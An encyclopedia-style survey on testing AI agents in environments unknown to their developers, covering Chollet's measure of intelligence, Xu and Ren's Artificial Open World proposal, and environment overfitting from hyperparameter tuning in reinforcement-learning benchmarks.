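# Evaluating agents in environments unknown to their developers

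## What it means for an environment to be unknown to developers

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment, acts in it and receives feedback. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that book train tickets through a website. The environment is the world or game around the agent, with its states, rules and goals. Researchers usually judge an agent by scoring what it does in an environment. A high score can mean that the agent is good at learning, or that its developers understood the environment well and built that understanding into the agent. One way to tell which is to test the agent in an environment that neither it nor its developers have seen.

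### The parts of a test

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard description of an environment in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function (the probability of each next state after an action) and a distribution of starting states. The agent often receives only a partial observation of the state. Its policy is its rule for choosing the next action. If the policy takes the whole history of observations and actions as input, the agent can adapt during a test without retraining.

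The developers are the people who design, train, tune or configure the agent. During training, the agent practises and its developers adjust it. Someone then tests how well it does, ideally on material not used in training. The agent's priors are all the knowledge it has when the test begins, whether a programmer wrote that knowledge in or the agent learned it in practice.

Many current agents consist of a language model and a harness, the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory, offers it tools and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of such an agent tests the harness and the model together. Developers can therefore prepare an agent for a particular game without changing the model, by writing advice about the game into the harness or choosing tools that happen to suit it.

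Being an agent implies very little about the range of domains a system can work in. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) quotes a definition that requires only the ability to sense an environment and a set of actions that modify it, and notes that such systems may remain confined to one domain.

### Four things that may be unknown

In a hypothetical maze game, the agent starts in one cell of a grid, can detect walls ahead and to either side, can turn or step forward, and has to reach a goal. There are four things about the game that a developer might not know.

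In the narrowest case, only the instance is unknown, such as the particular maze in the test. Reinforcement-learning researchers routinely withhold instances from training. In Procgen, OpenAI's suite of simple video games, a number called a seed determines each level. Under the standard protocol, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and is then scored on the full range of levels. Most of those levels are new to the agent, but its developers have been working on the same game throughout. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of an agent that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds, describes a similar split. Its ordinary evaluations start from saved points absent from the training data, but much else, such as menus, maps and items, stays the same.

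The family is the set of environments from which the instance comes. For the maze game, it might be all mazes of a certain size without loops. DeepMind's researchers also withheld whole games from SIMA 2, so that the agent met new visuals, menus and mechanics when they tested it in a game called ASKA and on tasks in Minecraft. Minecraft was unknown only in the sense that the agent had not practised in it. Material about the game is widespread, and the researchers wanted to see how far the agent could draw on what Gemini, the language model inside it, already contained about Minecraft.

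Families are easy to overcount. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 1,080 episodes of travel, office and software work, and they stress that these rest on only twenty-four base tasks. They built those tasks to differ in substance as well as in the people and organizations involved, a standard by which changing the color of a maze's walls would not create a new family.

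Each family of environments has a generator, the program or set of design rules that produces its instances. A developer who has the maze generator can make a million practice mazes without ever seeing the one in the test. Researchers disagree about whether this spoils the result. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, would let developers know how a test world arises, so long as they cannot know the particular world. They want the artificial world to arise in much the same way as the real one, so that a skill built on that knowledge would still be useful outside the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, warns that training on enough synthetic look-alikes can cover a test's domain so densely that the agent has little left to work out for itself. The two positions are compatible, because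 knowledge of a generator does less harm the more of the world the generator covers, and a maze generator covers only mazes.

An environment's interface is the form its observations take and the set of actions it offers. In most tests, developers know the interface in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* fully describes its interface, a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and at most seven kinds of action, but not what the actions mean or what the goal is. Skills carry over poorly when the interface changes. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents were trained with reinforcement learning in a single environment, then tested in others with different background knowledge, observations and actions. The average gain in the new environments was 3.32 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.44 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Performance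 was well below that in the training environment, and some agents got worse. Because the subject matter changed along with the interface, the experiment cannot show which change caused the poor transfer.

### Unknown to the system, unknown to the developers

Any of these four things can be new to the agent but known to its developers. In published work, "unseen" often means only that the environment is new to the agent. *MemCo* (2026) presents a method for language-model agents to pool their experience, and it defines an unseen environment as one in which the evaluated agent gathered no experience beforehand. Other agents may have worked there, and the evaluated agent may have access to what they learned through a shared memory. This definition is sensible for a study of pooled experience, but it doesn't limit what the developers know. In this case, the developers had themselves sorted the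 test's household tasks into kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, named two kinds of generalization in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. System-centric generalization is a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization is a system's ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developers have encountered. The second term also applies to systems that do not learn, since fixed programs can differ in how well they handle cases their programmers did not foresee.

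The usual statistics of machine learning are system-centric, including the generalisation gap, which the survey of zero-shot generalisation defines as an agent's expected return on the training instances minus its expected return on the test instances. A large gap suggests that the agent memorised the training instances, but a small gap is weak evidence that it learned to generalise. An agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and so is a program whose developer hard-coded the solution, because it does equally well on both sets.

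Chollet also ranked generalization in four levels. The lowest is no generalization, found in systems such as a sorting algorithm, which faces no uncertainty. Local generalization means handling new cases from a known distribution, within one task or a few that the developers scoped in advance. Chollet placed the machine learning of his day at this level, and an agent that can solve new mazes of a familiar kind also belongs there. Broad generalization means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen. His examples were a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks, across an unknown range of domains, that share only abstract features with what the system has encountered before. Xu and Ren broadly accept this scale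 and note that Chollet uses the word "intelligence" only for extreme generalization.

In the maze game, an agent needs local generalization to handle a new instance, but broader generalization to handle a new family. How much broader depends on how much the new family differs from the old one.

### Counting priors and experience

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gets out of what it starts with and what it goes through. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill, his formula is, with some indices left out:

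I = Avg over T in scope [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C ( P_C · GD / (P + E) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- I is the intelligence of the system over a scope, which is a chosen set of tasks. Avg takes the average over every task T in that set.
- θ_T is the level of skill required at task T, and ω_T is the weight the assessor gives to reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning the whole course of situations and feedback that the system goes through in training. The sum Σ_C runs over the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, and P_C is the probability of each.
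- GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience.

The last three rest on algorithmic complexity. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does so with y as an input. Write Sol for the shortest program that solves the task at the required skill, TrainSol for the shortest program that performs optimally in the training situations, IS₀ for the system before training, and IS_t for the system at step t of training. Then:

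GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

P = ( H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀) ) / H(Sol)

E = Σ_t ( H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t) ) / H(Sol)

GD is the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who holds both the best training-time solution and the initial system. The presence of IS₀ in that expression makes the measure developer-aware, because anything the developers wrote into the system lowers the difficulty. P is the share of the solution already inside the system at the start. E adds up how much closer each step's data brings the system to the solution. Data that repeats what the system already contains adds nothing. (P is narrower here than "priors" in ordinary usage, since anything the system learns in training on the task goes under E.)

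Priors and experience are in the denominator because either one can produce skill. A developer who understands the task completely can write the solution into the agent. A developer with unlimited training data can let the agent practise until every test case resembles something it has already done. Either agent will get an excellent score, but the score won't show how well it would do on another task. ARC Prize makes this point about priors, saying that if a system has extensive task-specific knowledge that humans lack, its performance measures how cleverly the developer encoded that knowledge.

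Nobody can calculate I for a real agent, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, so the formula is more useful as a list of what to account for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether a concept as broad as intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency. It accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, and a test designer needs to assume only that.

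### Two agents in a maze

Suppose that no maze in the family has loops. A traveller who keeps one hand on the wall in such a maze will always reach the goal. Agent A follows this rule because a programmer wrote it in. Agent B started without the rule and learned an equivalent policy by trial and error in several thousand practice mazes. The test designer draws 100 new mazes. Both agents solve all of them in the same number of steps, and both have a generalisation gap of zero.

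The designer now changes the mazes so that they have loops and the goal lies in a central chamber whose walls do not touch the outer wall. Each agent practices on a few small mazes of the new kind and then faces large ones. Agent A follows the outer wall back to its starting point and repeats this until the test ends. Agent B has the same policy, so it begins the same way. If its developers have frozen it, both agents score zero. If it can still learn, it may discover that it does better when it keeps track of the passages it has already used. The agents' equal scores on the first mazes did not show that B has a means of learning new rules, while A can get them only from its programmer.

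Suppose the wall-following rule takes 200 bits to write down. Agent A contains the whole rule from the start, so in Chollet's formula P = 1, E = 0 and GD = 0, and the first game contributes nothing to A's intelligence. It contributes nothing to B's either, because the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice mazes is presumably the wall-following rule itself, and the test requires nothing more, so GD is again zero. By this measure, testing any agent on new instances of a familiar family gives almost no evidence of its intelligence.

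Suppose the full solution to the second game takes 400 bits, and 200 of them are in neither the best solution to the small practice mazes nor B's initial system. GD is then 0.5. If B began with a twentieth of the solution (P = 0.05) and needed experience E = 1.2, the ratio GD / (P + E) is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. E can exceed 1 because an agent that forgets has to learn the same thing twice. A less forgetful learner with E = 0.95 would score 0.5. Agent A scores zero because it never reaches the required skill under any curriculum.

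The gap between the two agents' scores may not last. A's programmer can watch one failed run, look up a well-known rule for handling loops, such as marking each passage on the way through, and resubmit the agent the next morning. The scores are then equal again, an instance of what Xu and Ren call the trap of developers' experience. Some of what Agent B appears to have learned may also come from its developers, who might have chosen its memory, rewards or practice mazes with loops in mind.

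Agents much like A have topped real leaderboards. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) examines STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six kinds of website. STeP completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than double the best result in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had hard-coded policies for specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, several tasks required visiting a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, which STeP did by adding a fixed suffix to the web address. This policy fails on a site that arranges its addresses differently.

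### Whether it matters, if the agent works

The simplest objection is that a user may not care where a skill came from. Someone who needs to get through mazes without loops is well served by agent A, which is cheap and predictable and never needed training. Much useful software is like this. *AI Agents That Matter* accepts that hard-coding made sense for STeP, whose developers set out to build policies for fixed tasks they knew in advance. It also says that whether overfitting to a task is a problem depends on the agent's purpose. Similarly, according to the survey of zero-shot generalisation, final performance is a good metric when the test tasks are close to those the system will meet in use.

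The objection depends on whether future tasks resemble the tested ones. If they do, the score predicts performance, and how the agent achieved it has little practical importance. Otherwise, the user needs to know how the agent handles tasks its rules don't cover, which the score doesn't measure. Tasks that once resembled the tested ones can also change after the purchase, because websites change their layout. Small failure rates then compound over a long job. An agent that calls 24 hard-coded policies in a row, each with a 2% chance of being out of date, will finish only about 62% of the time.

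People other than users also rely on scores. A buyer may use the WebArena leaderboard to choose an agent for websites that differ from those in the benchmark. Others want to forecast how agents will affect work and society, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* argues that reasonable forecasts of an agent's impact require knowing how narrow or general it is. These people need to know how an agent will perform on tasks that nobody has listed yet, and a test on tasks the agent's developers have studied cannot show that.

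How much a benchmark should withhold from developers depends on the claim its score is meant to support. *AI Agents That Matter* proposes that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the training material. New samples are enough for an agent with one narrow task. An agent for a whole domain, such as web browsing, should face new tasks, and a fully general agent should face new domains. The paper checked 17 agent benchmarks against this standard in 2024. Only one of the eight domain-wide benchmarks held out tasks or planned to, and neither of the two fully general ones held out domains.

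## The Artificial Open World proposal

In 2022 Bowen Xu and Quansheng Ren of Peking University proposed the Artificial Open World, a design for testing agents in computer-generated worlds that differ from the real one in almost everything except how they form. They meant it for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims at a single system that can take on many kinds of task, including kinds its developers did not plan for. AGI researchers had discussed for years how to evaluate their systems but had not settled on a method.

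### The trap of developers' experience

The argument behind the proposal runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI agent should solve problems that neither it nor its developers have met before.
2. Developers need to examine the problems after a test, because a test that stays hidden does little to advance research.
3. Developers who have examined a problem can build a system for that problem alone, and it may outscore a more general system.
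4. Researchers need a test that stays valid long enough to compare agents over a fairly long period.
5. So a fixed set of problems cannot be that test.

Developers must see a test to learn from it, but once they have seen it, it no longer tests their agent in an environment unknown to them. Developers' experience causes this problem even when nobody cheats. A conscientious team that studies why its agent failed will remember what it found, and that knowledge will affect the next version whether or not anyone writes a rule for that particular problem.

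The claim that developers must see the problems is stronger than necessary. A team can learn a lot from practice problems while the scored ones stay hidden, and it can use scores alone to tell which of two versions did better, though not why an agent failed. The argument needs only the premise that the more developers learn from a problem, the less a later score on it reveals about their agent.

Xu and Ren blame closed environments, meaning those whose problems people can work through one by one. They call an environment open if its causal rules change over time and it keeps producing new problems. Go is artificial, simple and closed. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, comes from the real world and is complex, but it is also closed, because a large enough team can work through a complex set of problems as well as a simple one. Humans live in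 an environment that is real, complex and open.

One remedy is to keep inventing new problems by hand, as some game-playing competitions do. Xu and Ren instead wanted a program that generates new worlds without limit. Developers could study each world after its test, because what they learned would be of little use in the next one.

### Wang's warning and his definition of intelligence

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, had raised the same worry twelve years earlier in *The Evaluation of AGI Systems* (2010), warning that test problems may lead researchers to problem-specific solutions "no matter how carefully the problems are selected". Early AI researchers had chosen theorem proving and game playing in a similar spirit, but the resulting techniques did not carry over well to other fields.

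Chess is the best-known case. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) recounts that in 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell expected chess to require planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but the researchers found that they had learned how to build a chess program and little about human thought. People use those general abilities to play chess, but a program can take a shortcut.

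Xu and Ren apply Wang's warning to a proposal by Goertzel and Bugaj to educate agents in a kind of school and grade them on skills such as mathematics, music and story understanding. Adding subjects doesn't remove the difficulty, because developers can prepare an agent for each one.

Xu and Ren also take much of their idea of intelligence from Wang, who defines it as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. He means three things by "insufficient". The system is finite, so it cannot store everything or search every possibility. It works in real time, so a new task may interrupt the current one. And it is open, meaning that nobody specified the content of its tasks before developing it. Because this last condition depends on the developers as well as the system, a test on tasks they knew while building it leaves out part of what Wang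 means by intelligence.

Wang's 2010 paper recommends a more modest remedy than creating a new world, which is to compare AGI systems empirically with human intelligence and to analyze theoretically what each model assumes and implies. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) adds that every practical test has to use particular problems and that choosing them introduces bias, so each test provides some evidence but none is conclusive. Xu and Ren hoped for more, a single accepted criterion for comparing AGI agents.

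### How the world would come about

The design follows four principles, including independence and similarity. Independence means that knowledge of the real world, such as what a developer knows about human vision, need not apply in the artificial one. Similarity means that the artificial world arises by the same kind of process as the real world, so the real world resembles one of the worlds that process could produce. The two principles are compatible because the same kind of process can produce worlds with different contents.

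Openness requires some causal rules to change over time and new problems to keep appearing. Asymmetry requires that a world be easy to generate but that its parameters and structure be hard, or even impossible, to infer. Otherwise a developer could write an algorithm that extracts the parameters of any instance and derives the solutions from them.

Xu and Ren describe three steps of generation:

1. Differentiation. The program creates many entities of two kinds, positive and negative. The basic property of each is its position in space.
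2. Causation. Every two entities interact by some rule. Several of them can combine into a whole, which interacts with other wholes, so that the world acquires levels. A rule might be a second-order differential equation (the form that Newton's laws give to the motion of a planet) with random coefficients, or the program might choose the form of the equation at random too.
3. Minds. Some entities become the body of an agent, and a further set of causal rules links the body to the agent's mind.

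The rules at the lower levels stay fixed while those at the higher levels keep changing. Xu and Ren compare this with the real world, where the dynamics of microscopic particles are stable but a region's weather changes. The comparison is awkward for their notion of openness, because an agent with enough computing power could in principle predict the weather from fixed physical rules. Such a world is open only for agents that perceive it coarsely. Xu and Ren acknowledge that the term "causation" needs further clarification.

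Agents would perceive the world coarsely because of their interface with it. A sensor is a causal rule from the entities outside to the mind. It delivers a projection of them at limited resolution, much as a retina does not register single atoms. A motor is a causal rule in the opposite direction, by which the mind changes the positions of the entities in its body and through them affects the rest of the world. The body can be fixed and indestructible, which lets the test continue whatever happens, or it can evolve and be destructible, in which case survival becomes one of the agent's goals.

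The design keeps problems just as general. A problem is a pair (s_t, s′_t), where s_t is the state of the entities at time t and s′_t is a target state. A solution is a series of actions that turns the first state into the second. A program can produce such pairs endlessly, so watching an agent solve one does not give the developer a solution to the next. Xu and Ren think that Go, theorem proving, image recognition and language understanding should all be special cases, though they admit that this needs more justification. The claim is easy to accept for Go, where a win is a state of the board, but harder to accept for image recognition, which doesn't require changing anything in the photograph.

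### Measuring adaptation

An agent earns a score S for each problem it solves, and the score is higher if it needed fewer observations (O) and less time (D). The memory and computation that the agent used can serve to normalize S, so that a small program and a very large one compete on fairer terms. Xu and Ren then plot dS/dt, the rate at which the agent is scoring, and take three measures from the curve:

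- α, the speed of adaptation: how steeply the curve rises in a new situation
- β, the quality of adaptation: how high it gets
- γ, generalization: how well the rate holds up after the causal rules change

A function still to be chosen combines α, β and γ into a single value, I. Suppose agent P reaches 10 points an hour after two hours, then drops to 2 when the rules change. Agent Q takes five hours to reach 8 but drops only to 6. P is better on α and β, and Q is better on γ. Either could be rated more intelligent, depending on how much weight the function gives to γ.

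Wang also uses a derivative, with a slightly different meaning. S(t) is a system's problem-solving capability at time t, and S′(t) is how fast that capability is growing. An ordinary program has a constant S, so S′ is zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, so S′ is positive at first and shrinks towards zero. In a system that keeps adapting, S′ stays roughly constant. Wang identifies intelligence with S′ and calls S skill. He points out that the intelligence quotient originally had this form too, as mental age divided by actual age.

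If Xu and Ren's S is a running total of points, then their dS/dt corresponds to Wang's S, and the slope of their dS/dt curve corresponds to Wang's S′. The two approaches give different results for an agent whose developers wrote the whole solution into it. Such an agent scores at its full rate from the first minute. Wang's measure gives it no credit because it is not improving, while Xu and Ren's β gives it full credit. Xu and Ren do not specify whether a curve that starts at its peak counts as very fast adaptation or as none. They rely on the change of rules to expose such an agent through γ.

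The proposal describes the measure I as a lower bound on an agent's ability, since an agent may be able to solve problems but not attempt them. Developers may adjust some parameters to make their agents more active and so raise the bound. The test would have two stages. In the first, each agent is alone in its world, and I reflects only how well it understands that world. In the second, several agents share a world, where they compete, cooperate and perhaps develop language, and I becomes relative to the other agents.

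### A developer who knows the generator

The design keeps each instance unknown to developers, but they may know the program that generates all of them and can use that knowledge. For example, a world might have k levers, each of which moves one token along its own track. Pushing a normal lever up moves its token to the right, and pushing a reversed one up moves it to the left. Each lever's direction is a binary rule, so there are 2^k instances. A problem consists of the tokens' current arrangement and a target arrangement.

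With k = 20 there are 1,048,576 instances. A developer who knows the generator but has never seen an instance can write a short program that pushes every lever once, records which way each token moves, and then pushes the levers as needed. The first 20 pushes reveal all the rules. No agent can determine them with certainty in fewer, because each push answers one yes-or-no question and so at best halves the remaining possibilities. An agent that must also discover that levers come in two kinds, and that each moves a single token, will take longer, so the fixed program beats it in a world the program's developer has never seen.

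Adding levers doesn't help much. The number of instances grows exponentially with k, but the number of pushes needed to identify one grows only in proportion to k. With k = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion instances, and the program needs 40 pushes. Changing the rules during the test doesn't help either if developers know that levers can flip, because the program compares each movement with its prediction and corrects its record when they differ. It would therefore do well on γ, which was meant to expose such programs.

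A developer can train an agent on generated instances instead of writing the program. With enough instances, even a lookup table that treats each new input like the most similar stored one would do well. Chollet gives this example and recommends that benchmarks avoid tasks for which new data can be generated at will.

Xu and Ren could object that the lever world breaks their principle of asymmetry, since anyone can recover its parameters in a few pushes. But making the parameters harder to recover also hinders an honest learner, which has only the same observations. If no feasible amount of observation reveals how the levers behave, every agent fails. Asymmetry is useful only if it hides a world's fine detail but leaves coarser regularities for an agent to find, just as a cook can learn how a pan behaves without knowing where its atoms are. A programmer would then have to write something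 that searches for regularities, which comes close to writing a learner, instead of a short routine that reads off the parameters. Nobody has shown that random generation yields many worlds of this kind. Most random laws of interaction may produce only a clump of entities or a thinning cloud.

Xu and Ren's main reply is that knowledge of the generator is harmless if its worlds include one like ours, because a skill built on that knowledge would then also work in the real world. The lever solver does not meet that condition, since it works only on a panel of levers.

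The reply therefore depends entirely on the principle of similarity, which Xu and Ren sketch as two kinds of entity, interactions between them, and wholes built out of parts. When people adapt, they rely on things like solid objects, other people's intentions, and language, which a simulation that starts from scattered entities may never produce. A separate team could write a second generator on the same principles, keep it secret, and run the best agents from the first one in its worlds. If their scores collapsed, the first test had mostly measured knowledge of its generator.

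Chollet draws the opposite conclusion about generators. Most of the tasks in his benchmark, ARC, are handmade because he considers a fixed "master" program for generating tasks a weakness. Someone had to write such a program, so it is presumably simple, and anyone who reverse-engineers it can solve every task it produces. He suggests using either a "teacher" program that keeps learning or a human arbiter. The teacher would leave no fixed generator to reverse-engineer. The arbiter would take the game an agent trained on and design variants with new kinds of play, so that the agent's developers would know neither the family of environments nor the specific instance in advance.

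### Human priors or random worlds

Any generator produces some worlds more often than others, which gives an advantage to agents that happen to expect those worlds. Researchers disagree about whether generators should favour worlds that suit people.

Chollet argues that they should. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two problem-solving algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An agent can therefore be good at only some range of problems, and the range that matters to us is the human one. Human intelligence is specialized too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, have more trouble with three-dimensional ones, and can hardly handle four-dimensional ones at all. Chollet concludes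 that a test should compare agents with people and should assume only core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, agents, number and geometry that people seem to have from early childhood. ARC Prize kept this rule in the second version of his benchmark.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) defines an agent as more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. Pfister and Jud propose randomly generated worlds that share nothing except that each contains some regularities. They give the example of a test in ten worlds. In one, the agent controls a robot on a simulated Mars and has to build housing for astronauts. In another, a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe, it must produce a certain chemical element with an alien body. In a third, it has no body and can only predict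 what will happen next. No agent would enter the same world twice. Human core knowledge built in by a programmer would mislead the agent in any world where that knowledge was false.

The Artificial Open World proposal rejects the claim that a test needs a human frame of reference, arguing that an examiner can set any goal in any world as long as there is a way to measure how far the agent achieves it. According to the proposal, a human frame could also lead developers back to building skills instead of intelligence, and could leave agents poorly prepared for domains such as the world of bacteria or deep space, where human habits of thought may be of little use. Its example is classical physics, a human assumption that works for everyday purposes and fails elsewhere.

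The lever world shows why generating worlds at random is not enough to test generalization. If all 2^k instances are equally likely, an agent that has tried 19 of 20 levers can do no better than chance in predicting the last one, because there is no pattern to generalize. An agent that expects neighbouring levers to work the same way will do well in worlds where they usually do and badly in worlds where they usually differ. Which agent scores best therefore depends on how often the designer of the test includes each kind of world.

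Pfister and Jud call this a dilemma. The more an algorithm assumes about its worlds, the more efficient it is where the assumptions hold, but the fewer worlds it covers. They try to assume as little as possible, only some regularity, but this does not determine how often each kind of regularity should occur. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports a similar difficulty for a well-known measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives more weight to those that a chosen reference computer can describe briefly. Any agent can come out as optimal if the reference computer is chosen to suit it. José Hernández-Orallo seems to have been aware of the problem when he spoke at the 2010 AGI Conference about worlds for testing both biological and artificial systems. The title of his talk, listed in the *AGI-10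 Press Release* (2010), includes the phrase "(hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class".

Using humans as the frame of reference has its own problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no defined reference point, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks on which to compare them. A test designer can partly address this by recruiting people and recording their performance on the test itself. Wang writes that it is pointless to give human problems to a robot whose sensors and actuators are nothing like ours, and he considers ARC too focused on vision to suit his own reasoning system, NARS.

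Each approach to keeping a test unknown to developers has a drawback. Developers can learn what the tasks consist of from a published list of core knowledge. Pfister and Jud note that a small, finite set of operations can represent the whole list, which allows a program to search through combinations of them. Random worlds have no such list, but they also have no human baseline. If an agent scores zero in a world that no person can understand, the examiner cannot tell whether the agent is weak or the world has nothing in it to learn. The examiner could plant a regularity and write a reference program that exploits it, but that regularity would then be one a person had thought of. Pfister and Jud concede that their worlds would have to be computable and within human imagination, so a skill tailored to them is possible in theory. As safeguards, they suggest counting an agent's training time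 and limiting its size.

Xu and Ren's position lies between the two. They want no human priors in the content of a world, but their principle of similarity is a strong assumption about how worlds arise, drawn from the only world people know.

### Whether anyone has built it

Xu and Ren left the formal definition and the software to future work, and no implementation appears to have followed. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a 2024 paper by Wang and Xu, but it is about causal inference in NARS. The list is weak evidence that no implementation exists, since it would omit anything Xu published without Wang. Pfister and Jud have not implemented their benchmark either. They suggest starting from a modified version of Genesis, a physics engine for robotics, although such an engine would probably include some of the everyday physics they want to keep out.

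Anyone building the Artificial Open World would have to fill several gaps in the proposal. Xu and Ren do not know how to measure memory and computation fairly across different designs. They have no way to correct the score when the world would have reached the target state without the agent. They also leave open how an agent would learn what its target is, since the world begins without any language for telling it.

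## Reinforcement-learning benchmarks tuned to known environments

In the Artificial Open World, a program would generate whole worlds. Eleven years earlier, reinforcement-learning researchers had proposed a smaller version of this idea that they could build immediately, which was to take a familiar test environment and randomly change some of its features for every trial. They worried that developers were tuning agents to one environment and then presenting the resulting score as evidence of a better learning method.

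### How tuning raises a score

Before an agent starts to learn, its developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far a single reward shifts the agent's estimates and how often it tries a random action. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, the agent has to get an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. A developer who tries fifty combinations of settings on Mountain Car and keeps the best has put some knowledge of that environment into the agent. This raises the agent's score, but the agent may be no better at learning anything else. In the extreme case, the developer installs the best policy from the start, and the agent outscores every competitor that has to learn.

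Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) use this example in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* to explain environment overfitting, which occurs when developers customize a learning algorithm so closely to its test environment that it does poorly in other environments for which they intended it. Unlike the more familiar kind of overfitting, in which a program memorizes its training examples, environment overfitting is in the learning algorithm itself, so repeating the test with new random numbers does not expose it.

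Tuning an agent to the environments it is meant for is a different matter. Whiteson and colleagues call that fitting and consider it desirable.

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to the problem because developers usually have the simulator. In other branches of machine learning, scarce data leave developers unsure where the next examples will come from, so they favour methods that work for a range of sources. With a simulator, they can try settings for as long as they like, and may have little left to learn about the environment by the time of the test. Whiteson and colleagues analyse a developer who cares only about the score. They think real bias is mostly unintentional, but a test that withstands a selfish developer also spares honest ones from having to guard against their own bias.

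### The best of fifty settings

A developer can raise a score without understanding anything about the environment. Suppose 50 settings are equally good and the developer measures each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The highest of the 50 measurements will, on average, be about 2.25σ above the setting's true performance. The excess would be 1.54σ for 10 settings and 3.24σ for 1,000, so, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, researchers can report ever higher performance just by trying more settings.

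The usual remedy is to run the winner again with new random seeds and report only the second result. This removes the luck of the first runs, but a setting may also happen to suit the particular environment, and that advantage will show up again in every new run there. The two effects are easier to separate if each score is written as a sum:

score = general ability + fit to this environment + luck in this run

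Suppose all 50 settings have the same general ability, but their scores vary with fit, which has a standard deviation of 4 points, and luck, which has a standard deviation of 3. The combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the winner of a single round of runs scores on average 2.25 × 5 = 11.25 points above its general ability. Fit accounts for 16/25 of the variance, so it contributes 7.2 of those points. If fit is independent across environments, averaging over m environments divides its standard deviation by √m. The table gives the winner's expected lead over its general ability, in points.

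| How the developer compares the 50 settings | On the runs used to choose | On fresh runs in the same environments | In new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 environment, 1 run each | 11.25 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 1 environment, 25 runs each | 9.1 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 25 environments, 1 run in each | 2.25 | 1.44 | 0 |

The second and third rows use the same number of runs. Extra runs in one environment reduce the effect of luck but make the developer better at finding the setting that suits that environment. Spreading the runs over 25 environments removes most of both effects, but not an advantage that comes from a feature all 25 share. For example, if every maze lacks loops, a setting that favours wall-following will do well in all of them and keep its advantage in the average.

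Tuning algorithms separately for each environment can make comparisons between them unreliable. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms in six small environments, 250 times for each hyperparameter setting. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With separate tuning and three runs per setting, the ranking in one environment, Cliff World, was wrong in 54% of the simulated papers. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 14%. When each algorithm had to use one setting in all six environments, three runs per setting gave the correct overall ranking every time.

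The single setting also lowered scores, in some runs by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The DeepQ agent had looked reliable when tuned separately for each environment, but with the single setting it did worse than random play in two of the six. Patterson and colleagues interpret a larger drop as more environment overfitting. Part of the drop may instead reflect that different environments need different settings, but a developer can choose the right setting only if she knows the environment in advance.

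### Drawing the environment at random

To limit what developers can know, Whiteson and colleagues define a generalized environment G = (Θ, μ), where Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution over them. For each trial, the evaluator draws a new environment from Θ according to μ, and the agent's result summarizes its performance over many trials.

One example is a helicopter task from the Reinforcement Learning Competitions. The agent has to keep a simulated helicopter as close as possible to a fixed point, in wind that differs from trial to trial, without being told what the wind is. Even if the developer tunes the agent for months, it still has to discover the wind in flight. If the wind were always the same, the agent would have nothing to discover, and a planning program given the simulator would be enough.

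An evaluator can publish G or hide it. If G is published, developers can draw as many practice environments as they want and tune their agents to G, though not to the particular environments in the test. The lever-world program that pushes every lever once would do very well, and by this standard it would count as fit rather than overfit if panels of levers are what the evaluator cares about. Tuning to G becomes a problem when G only approximates the real target. For example, an evaluator who knows little about the winds over a real airfield has to guess μ, and an agent may then exploit the guess. Whiteson and colleagues call this "uncertainty overfitting".

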